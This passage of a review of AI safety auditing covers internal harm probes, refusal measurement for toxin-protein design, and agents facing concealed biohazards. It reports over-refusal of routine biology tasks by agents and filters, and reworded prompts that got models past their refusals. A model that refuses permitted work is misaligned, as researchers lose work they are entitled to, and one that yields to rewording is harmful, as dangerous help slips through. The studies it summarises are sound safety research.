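| Hazard-adjacent | 67 | 39 | 33 | 33 |

By this measure, 39 of the 67 refusals of hazard-adjacent prompts were shallow. But a model may have to represent a hazard to refuse it, as with the word "phishing" in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The refusal features are even harder to interpret. Assuming that DeLeeuw's flag applies only to answered prompts, these features were active in 191 of the 193 answers, so they are very unlikely to cause refusals. DeLeeuw suggests they may detect biology in general. They might also be active on almost any text, since DeLeeuw reports no comparison with unrelated subjects.

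A side experiment tested whether models refuse prompts because of danger or something else. Gemma 2 had refused none of the original hazard-adjacent prompts, but it refused 25% to 50% of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal in the United States but not biologically toxic. Llama showed the reverse pattern, answering every psilocybin question. Each group had only three or four prompts, so the results are only weak evidence that some models react to legality or taboo.

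### Does divergence predict behaviour?

DeLeeuw's clearest result comes from Gemma 4. Its 59 answers had an average $D$ of 0.896 and its 16 refusals averaged 0.249, with no overlap. The formula for $D$ already includes the label for whether the model answered or refused, so this gap doesn't show that $D$ can predict refusals. Even if the model's features were identical on every prompt, $D$ would take one value for answers and another for refusals.

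The small spread of the scores suggests that something close to this happened. The standard deviation was 0.001 among the answers and 0.004 among the refusals, although the prompts ranged from school biology to pandemic pathogens. If the features had varied much from prompt to prompt, the scores would have varied too. The label probably accounts for nearly all of the gap.

Gemma 4's refusals were easy to lose, although a score as low as 0.249 should also mean that they were deep and therefore sturdy. In another run, the model refused 65 of the 75 prompts in the standard chat format and none of them without it. Both Gemma models also refused no prompts when DeLeeuw capped their answers at 80 tokens. Both tests are harsh, because chat models learn to refuse in that format and a short cap may cut off an answer before the refusal comes.

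On Gemma 2, $D$ rose with risk, from 0.467 for benign prompts to 0.669 for hazard-adjacent ones. But DeLeeuw had fitted the matrix $T$ to the same 75 prompts. With a matrix fitted to differently worded prompts, the benign prompts scored higher than the hazard-adjacent ones.

So far, $D$ describes how a model's activations relate to a label the judges have already assigned. A study could test its predictive value by scoring a set of refusals, rewording the requests, and checking whether high-scoring refusals fail more often. DeLeeuw reports no such test. $D$ also can't be used to identify a weak category before anyone grades answers in it, because calculating it requires a completed and labelled response.

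### Measuring what the model produces

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, examined the content of models' answers as well as their refusals. They gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxin proteins, all based on toxins in a public database. A model that complies returns a string of letters that could be a working protein or gibberish, and judge models can't distinguish the two. When the researchers asked five judge models to find the threatening outputs among one model's answers, the best found 17.5% and the other four found almost none.

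The researchers therefore passed every answer through three stages. A judge model removes refusals, protein-modelling software rejects sequences that don't resemble real proteins, and a classifier predicts whether the rest are toxic. The functional harmfulness rate (FHR) is the share of all $N$ requests that lead to a sequence passing every stage:

$$\text{FHR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, p_i \, t_i$$

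Here $c_i$, $p_i$ and $t_i$ are 1 if the answer to request $i$ passes the compliance, plausibility and toxicity stages, respectively, and 0 if it doesn't.

Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so passing all three stages doesn't prove that a protein works, only that computer models predict it will. The toxicity classifier is unreliable on artificial sequences. It flagged as toxic about 57% of random sequences built from the same mix of amino acids as real toxins. The plausibility stage compensates for this, and none of the 1,893 random sequences tested passed all three stages.

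The FHR ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. Its correlation with the refusal rate was −0.05, which is practically zero. To see why, let $R$ be the refusal rate and $q$ the share of unrefused requests that produce a passing sequence:

$$\text{FHR} = (1 - R)\,q$$

GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but their FHRs were nearly the same, at 24.1% and 24.4%. GPT-5.2's greater skill on the requests it did not refuse offset its refusals. Its $q$ was $0.241 / 0.577 \approx 0.42$, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.

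### Low capability mistaken for safety

Quan and colleagues divide the models into three groups.

| Group | Models | Refusal rate | FHR | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-dominated | 5 | Over 90% | At most 1.1% | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 |
| Capability-limited | 9 | At most 90% | Under 5% | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 2 13B |
| Elevated-risk | 18 | At most 90% | 5% or more | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B |

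None of the nine capability-limited models refused more than 5.9% of the requests. They were bad at designing proteins, so they rarely produced a plausible toxin. If a developer improved such a model's biology skills and left its safety training alone, the model could move into the elevated-risk group without any change in its refusal rate. A test that measured only harmful output would pass the model until that happened. To catch the problem early, an auditor needs to measure refusals and capability separately.

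The distinction between categories matters more than their exact boundaries. Llama 3.1 8B counts as elevated-risk at 6.3%, and Qwen3-14B as capability-limited at 3.5%. The FHR also depends on how plausible a sequence has to be to count. Under a stricter plausibility requirement, GPT-4o's rate fell from 25.2% to 4.8%, but that requirement would have rejected a third of the real toxins.

The models that mostly refuse also differ from one another. On reworded versions of 50 prompts, GPT-5's FHR rose to as much as 52%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at zero. GPT-5 clearly had the capability, and its refusals depended on familiar wording.

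Some models recognized the subject of a request but misjudged the request itself. In its written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B identified two similar requests as being about toxins, then rejected one as against policy and approved the other. For a third request, it began designing the requested sequence without considering safety.

Quan and colleagues trained a small classifier on 600 prompts, which blocked 98.9% of the toxin requests and only 1% of harmless protein requests. The classifier needed only the prompt, because the requests described what each toxin does. The seven requests it missed involved toxins with ordinary research uses, most of them in medicine.

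### Missed threats and blocked research

A filter that reads prompts is much less useful when the hazard is in the data. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which can open files and run analyses. Fourteen experts wrote 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file, and 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. The researchers ran 16 pairings of a model with agent software, such as Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, three times on every task.

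The pairings refused between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards and between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards, so their Youden's J would be negative. The two rates correlated at 0.91 across pairings, which suggests that a general sensitivity to biological language causes both kinds of refusal. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the experts had written the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs.

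Most refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. Because the agent hasn't yet examined the file when the filter acts, the filter is unlikely to detect a hazard in it.

Wintermute and colleagues then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. An agent got credit only if it also named a risk that a human reviewer had identified, so refusing every task wouldn't have been enough. But GPT-5.5 also refused routine tasks more often, declining 20% of them itself. The researchers call the improvement preliminary because the filters had blocked so many runs.

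Some refusals of routine tasks may be defensible. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that the tasks are perfectly safe, and a public chatbot might reasonably refuse work that a service for verified scientists should allow. Developers have since released newer models, and their filters change quickly, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

Quan and colleagues found that a model that can't design proteins looks safe when they measure its output. Limited capability has the opposite effect here, because an agent that can't analyse a protein will miss the hazard in a file and carry on. Refusal rates don't show whether an agent that carried on lacked the skill to find the hazard or found it and continued.

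### Comparing the evidence from inside and outside

Both kinds of study found refusal signals that are tied more closely to biological subject matter than to danger. DeLeeuw found this in the features of one small open model, while Wintermute and colleagues found it mainly in the filters around commercial models. These are different mechanisms, so neither result confirms the other. DeLeeuw also claims that hazard features stay active during many refusals, but no behavioural evidence shows that this matters.

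The behavioural studies also measured whether a filter or the model refused and whether an answer would be useful to an attacker, neither of which a divergence score captures. They provide much less evidence about why a model complied. An internal measurement could help most with the concealed hazards. An auditor could give an open-weight agent the same request twice, once with a toxin in the file and once with a harmless protein, and record the harm signal before and after the agent analyses each file. If the signal rose only for the toxin and the agent continued anyway, the weakness would be in turning recognition into refusal. If the signal never rose, the auditor could check whether the agent lacked the biological skill by asking it to identify the protein.

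Such a test would need a harm signal that works for biology, and researchers can't simply borrow one from another category. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on chemical and biological requests in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Different parts of the network worked best for biology and chemistry, so its method reads a different kind of activation for each. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), extending its probes to biological weapons will probably take new training data, clear policies and separate evaluations. For specialised models that generate proteins instead of text, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the interpretability results as preliminary and largely correlational.

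## Can a gap found inside a model be trusted?

An auditor who uses a model's activations to flag a category of harm is predicting that the model will fail on that category more often than on others. The prediction should hold on prompts that weren't used to build the measurement. It should also be more accurate than a prediction from a small benchmark that takes the same resources.

### Beating ten prompts per category

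A researcher could test this by building the measurement on categories the model handles well, fixing every setting, and then scoring the prompts in the remaining categories without looking at any of the model's answers. The average scores would rank those categories from most to least likely to fail. The researcher would then measure the real failure rates on a large set of new prompts and use a rank correlation to check how closely the two rankings agree.

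A small benchmark also produces a ranking, and statistics can estimate how good it is. Let $p$ be a category's true failure rate, $V$ the variance of these rates across categories, and $n$ the number of benchmark prompts in each. If the judge makes no mistakes, the correlation between the benchmark's rates and the true ones is roughly

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + \overline{p(1-p)}/n}}$$

where the bar means an average over categories. Suppose failure rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Then $V = 0.0225$, $\overline{p(1-p)} = 0.1375$, and ten prompts per category give a correlation of about 0.79. An internal measurement would struggle to beat that. If the rates average 3% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same benchmark manages only about 0.35. Internal measurements therefore have the most to offer on models that seldom fail.

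Reading activations is cheaper than grading answers, so an auditor can score many more prompts for the same money. That advantage shrinks if people have to write the prompts, because collecting an answer adds little to the cost of a good prompt.

The test needs two more comparisons. A text classifier with no access to the model might rank the categories equally well, in which case the activations add nothing. Ranking the categories by other models' average failure rates might also work as well, since models often share weaknesses. For example, all five open models that Bugaud tested helped with most surveillance requests.

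No published study appears to have run this test. The closest ones score individual prompts instead of ranking categories.

### What happens with individual prompts

Mishra and colleagues compared 38 ways of reading harm from activations on 15 open models. Most of their 2,248 test prompts were harmful requests reworded to look more innocent, and the rest were harmless requests reworded to look suspicious. The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They set each method's threshold so that it flagged harmless prompts as often as the model refused them. This prevents a method from looking better just because it flags more prompts overall.

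| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Original harm score, last instruction token | 23% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 31.5% |
| Text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 39.5% |
| Original harm score, last template token | 43.9% |

The last method is less successful than it looks, because the score at that token mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Much of its lead also comes from the crude way the researchers counted refusals. They searched for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. When they audited 135 replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help.

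The activations had one clear advantage, which was in detecting harmful requests that came with a respectable-sounding reason. The probe ranked these above harmless prompts about 11 percentage points more often than the text classifier did, and it did better in all 15 models. It needed 2,000 labelled examples of each kind to do so.

An average over a category could be more reliable than these scores for single prompts, because random errors partly cancel. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove errors that affect every prompt in the category.

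A score that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones can still be lower for the harmful prompts that get past safety training than for those that don't. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied 100 harmful prompts disguised to get past a Llama model's safety training, of which 27 obtained harmful answers. A prompt that succeeded had a higher internal harm score than one that failed only 22% of the time. This is a serious fault in a filter that blocks high scores, but it is more encouraging for an audit. An auditor looking for unrecognised harm treats a low score as the warning sign, and the successful prompt had the lower score 78% of the time. A readout that Luo and colleagues trained on the outcomes reached 93%, but it needs graded answers, which an early warning is supposed to make unnecessary.

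### Is the probe only reading the words?

A probe can score well by picking up on vocabulary. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 10,583 harmful prompts to identify ten harm categories from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on 982 others. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which for each category is the chance that a random prompt from the category gets a higher score for it than a random prompt from outside. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

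The best of the model's 28 blocks, or layers, gave an average AUROC of 0.937. With the training labels shuffled, the figure was 0.497, so the readout had learned something real. But the very first block already gave 0.903. At that stage the model has done little more than gather information about which words the prompt contains. About 92% of the readout's advantage over guessing was therefore available before most of the processing:

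$$\frac{0.903 - 0.5}{0.937 - 0.5} \approx 0.92$$

The scores for separate categories ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. Harassment may have scored lowest because it shares more of its vocabulary with the other categories, so its score doesn't show that safety training covers it worst. The accuracy of Shah and colleagues' probes can't be used to rank the harms either, because it was about the same for all 55 subcategories.

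Karne measured how much wording alone can change a harm score, in standard deviations of the scores for harmless requests. In their least direct wording, the requests that Gemma 4 answered scored 2.2 and those it refused scored 2.9. In a blunter wording, the same two groups scored 3.7 and 4.4. The blunter wording raised both scores by 1.5, about twice the 0.7 gap between refused and answered requests. If an auditor's surveillance prompts are indirect and the fraud prompts are blunt, surveillance could look poorly covered just because of the wording.

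Matched pairs like Park and colleagues' partly solve this problem, because both prompts contain the words for the topic and a probe can't use those words to tell them apart. The probe's task is then much harder. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on harmful and harmless prompts about the same topic.

The prompts in each pair must still differ in some words, and the difference may be more obvious in some categories than others, as with Park and colleagues' hate and fraud prompts. An auditor can reduce this imbalance by writing every request at several levels of directness and comparing categories at the same level. Training a text classifier on the same pairs would then show how much information the activations add beyond the wording. A developer can also run the same prompts through a copy of the model saved before safety training.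 If the scores are the same in both copies, they reflect what the model learned from general text and are not evidence about safety coverage.

### Steering against random directions

Steering can show whether a model uses a signal. But adding any large vector to the model's activations disturbs it, and it may then refuse more often for reasons unrelated to the chosen concept. Researchers check for this by repeating the experiment with random directions.

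*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* shows why the check matters. The paper fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. During training, it added the direction of a sycophancy feature from an SAE to the activations, then removed it before testing. The added direction was meant to supply the sycophancy so that the model would learn less of it. In the largest model, this cut the share of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

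Making a model less sycophantic might also make it refuse more harmful requests. On 296 such requests, the refusal rate rose by 1.7 points in the largest model and fell by 7.1 points in the smallest. Random SAE directions matched or exceeded the gains in refusal, so the small improvement can't be credited to the sycophancy feature specifically.

The random directions were much worse at controlling sycophancy itself. The researchers compared models trained with a direction subtracted and with it added, and took the difference in their sycophancy rates:

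| Model | Sycophancy feature | Best of three random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 36.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.0 points | 15.0 points |

The same direction can have a specific effect on one behaviour and no special effect on another, so researchers need a random control for each claim. Three random directions are rather few, because a direction with no special effect would still rank first among the four in a single model 25% of the time, though it would do so in all three models less than 2% of the time.

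Some of the steering results described earlier pass this check, including Kompella and Mahajan's, whose harm direction restored far more refusals than a random one. An audit of separate categories also needs a stricter control. If a fraud direction makes a model refuse surveillance requests as effectively as a surveillance direction does, the experiment has found a general refusal signal rather than one specific to surveillance.

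### Missing features and closed models

SAEs work well for harms that are common in ordinary text. In *Qwen-Scope*, a rule flagged a text as toxic if any of a few chosen features was active. The rule's F1 score on English text was above 0.90. F1 combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flags that are correct.

An SAE may not have a separate feature for a rare harm. It learns to reconstruct activations accurately on average, so a concept that appears in one document in ten million has almost no effect on its training. The SAE may ignore the concept or merge it into a broader feature. The Qwen team also trained the SAEs for six of its seven models on versions without instruction tuning. Those SAEs may lack features for anything a model learns only in post-training, which includes safety training.

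An auditor who already suspects a harm can check for this by looking for a feature that separates matched harmful and harmless prompts, and by testing whether the SAE reconstructs activations less accurately on those prompts than on others. If the SAE has no suitable feature, the auditor can build a difference-in-means direction from the same pairs. Neither step helps with harms that nobody suspects.

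Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, but they could study an open model and assume the closed one is similar. Park and colleagues' results suggest this would work better for harm recognition than for refusal, since their three models' rankings of the categories were more alike for judged harm than for refusals. Developers could also publish internal scores for their own models. Outsiders would have to take those scores on trust, whereas they can check a published refusal rate by sending prompts.

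### Choosing better test prompts

Even if internal signals don't predict failures, they can help testers choose prompts for an ordinary audit. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Researchers adapted this to small neural networks by counting how many neurons a test set activates, a measure called neuron coverage.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined whether neuron coverage measures used on smaller models also suit large language models. Many were impractical. Some need activations for all the training data, and storing activations for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. The researchers kept five measures and found that neuron coverage differed clearly between normal queries and attempts to get around safety training. A detector based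 on neuron activity told the two apart with an average accuracy of 93.61%. This is a good detection result, but it doesn't show that a test set with high neuron coverage is thorough, because any unusual prompt can activate new neurons, including a harmless request for a recipe.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to count only activity related to safety. They begin with 100 harmful prompts spread evenly over the categories of interest. A standard method called principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which the activations for these prompts vary most. If $h(x)$ is the activation for a test prompt $x$ and $\mu_0$ is the average for the 100 prompts, the score on direction $v_j$ is

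$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu_0)$$

The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. A typical test set taken from SORRY-Bench activated 53% of the directions in Vicuna-7B, or about 34 of the 64. The other measures count things such as pairs of directions that are active at once.

To validate the coverage measures, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a test set and recorded how much each measure rose. A good measure should rise for new harmful prompts and hardly change for other prompts. The table shows averages over three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

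| Prompts added to the SORRY-Bench test set | Change in RACC | Change in neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% |
| Rephrased versions of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |

Neuron coverage rose most for the useless prompts. RACC also rose with the range of harms. On a second benchmark, raising the number of harm categories from two to ten while keeping the test set at 100 prompts increased RACC by 52% and neuron coverage by 1%.

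The researchers then used both kinds of measure to pick prompts from a pool in which half were rephrasings or harmless. After they had selected half of the SORRY-Bench pool, the average of RACC's three single-direction measures had picked out 74.7% of the useful prompts, compared with 25.3% for neuron coverage and about 50% expected from random selection.

These results measure the quality of a test set, not which categories a model fails in, and RACC has limits even as a guide to testing. The original 100 prompts are all harmful, so the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, which could include length or style as well as the type of harm. With the same threshold, similar test sets activated about half of the directions in Vicuna and Llama 2 but 99% in Qwen2.5, so the raw figures can't be compared between models.

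RACC also depends on a chosen list of harms. When the test prompts came from categories absent from the original 100, coverage was 25% lower than when the categories matched. Wei and colleagues count this as a strength because it shows that RACC measures the concepts they chose. But it is a problem for an auditor looking for an overlooked harm, because prompts about that harm would seem less worth including.

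### Finding benchmarks that test the same thing

SAE features can show how much two benchmarks have in common before anyone runs a full evaluation. Let $F(D)$ be the set of features that at least one question in benchmark $D$ activates. *Qwen-Scope* defines the share of one benchmark's features that another also activates as

$$\text{overlap}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1) \cap F(D_2)|}{|F(D_1)|}$$

The overlap between two datasets' features depends on which dataset is the baseline. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that the school maths set GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Both percentages count the same shared features, so MATH must activate about 6.3 times as many features in total as GSM8K.

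The Qwen team checked whether benchmarks with similar features also produce similar results. Across 28 pairs, the correlation between feature overlap and similarity in models' scores was 0.68. It rose to 0.76 after the team controlled for better models' tendency to do better on everything.

The team also estimated how redundant a benchmark's questions are. The questions are redundant if a small random sample of them ranks models in nearly the same order as the full set. Measuring that directly requires running many models, so the team instead measured how quickly the list of active features stops growing as questions are added. Across 17 benchmarks and 26 versions of a model, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

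These benchmarks all test capabilities such as maths, coding and general knowledge. A safety team could use the same formula to see whether new surveillance prompts would add anything to its existing tests. If the existing tests activate only 100 of the 400 features that the new prompts activate, the overlap is 25% and the new prompts are probably worth including. Low overlap is a stronger reason to add prompts than high overlap is to leave them out. A small sample may be enough to rank models, but finding a failure that happens once in several hundred requests takes several hundred prompts, even if the prompts look similar.

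### Comparing the three methods

Internal analysis, benchmark audits and red-teaming have different weaknesses, so a result from one is more convincing when another supports it.

| | Internal analysis | Benchmark audit | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Activations; also the safety training data for feature coverage | Ability to send prompts | Ability to send prompts, often many times |
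| **Main costs** | Building and checking probes or SAEs; scoring more prompts is then cheap | Writing prompts, then generating and grading answers | Skilled testers or many automated attempts, plus grading |
| **What it can discover** | Harms missing from the training data; whether a model failed to recognise a harm | The failure rate in each listed category | Failures that nobody predicted |
| **Typical false alarms** | Unusual wording; missing features for harms that the model refuses anyway | Prompts that the developer's policy allows; bad luck in small samples; guard-model errors | Mild answers counted as failures; categories that testers tried hardest to break |
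| **Typical misses** | Harms without a feature; recognised harms that the model still answers | Unlisted harms; rare failures; unfamiliar wording | Harms outside the testers' instructions or imagination |

An outside auditor will usually have to rely on the last two methods, but a developer can use all three and can start with internal analysis to decide where to focus testing.

### An invented audit of three categories

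Suppose a developer wants its model to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests in each of three categories: covert tracking, wildlife trafficking and fake charity appeals. An auditor finds 20 SAE features relevant to each category and counts how many the safety training data activates. The auditor then reads the model's activations on 200 harmful prompts per category and counts a prompt as recognised if its harm score is above a cutoff set on other categories. Finally, the model answers 20 of these prompts from each category.

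With so few answers, the refusal rates need confidence intervals. If the observed rate is $\hat{p}$ and the number of answers is $n$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The model refuses 11 of the 20 tracking requests, so $\hat{p} = 0.55$ and the interval is $(0.646 \pm 0.238)/1.192$, or 34% to 74%. The brackets in the table give the intervals for recognition and refusal.

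| Category | Features activated by the safety data | Recognised as harmful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tracking | 18 of 20 | 94% (90–97%) | 55% (34–74%) |
| Wildlife trafficking | 6 of 20 | 60% (53–67%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Fake charity appeals | 8 of 20 | 95% (91–97%) | 95% (76–99%) |

The refusal test clearly identifies only one gap, covert tracking, which is the only category whose interval lies entirely below 90%. Neither internal measurement flags this gap, because the training data contains plenty of relevant examples and the model nearly always detects the harm.

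The refusals alone don't rule out that wildlife trafficking meets the target, but feature coverage and recognition both suggest a problem. To test whether indirect wording is the cause, the auditor first rewrites the wildlife prompts to be as blunt as the tracking ones. Recognition rises only to 66%, so the wording can't be the main cause.

Feature coverage also indicates a gap for fake charity appeals, but the other two measurements do not. The model may have learned to refuse these requests from training examples about other kinds of fraud.

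The auditor now tests all three categories on 200 new prompts each:

| Category | Refused, second round | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Covert tracking | 54% (47–61%) | The model recognises the harm but often answers |
| Wildlife trafficking | 65% (58–71%) | The model often fails to recognise the harm |
| Fake charity appeals | 96% (92–98%) | The feature-coverage warning was a false alarm |

If the model recognises about 94% of tracking requests and refuses 54%, it recognises but still answers at least about 40% of them. The developer should strengthen the link between recognition and refusal for tracking requests, and add training examples about wildlife trafficking.

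With only three categories, the auditor could have skipped the internal measurements and tested 200 prompts in each from the start. With a longer list, the measurements can reduce the number of answers needed. Testing 200 prompts in each of 44 categories takes 8,800 answers. A first round of 20 per category takes 880, and if the three measurements together flag eight categories, a second round of 200 in each adds 1,600, for a total of 2,480. The auditor would still need 8,800 prompts for the recognition scores, so the method saves money only if those prompts already exist or are cheap to produce.
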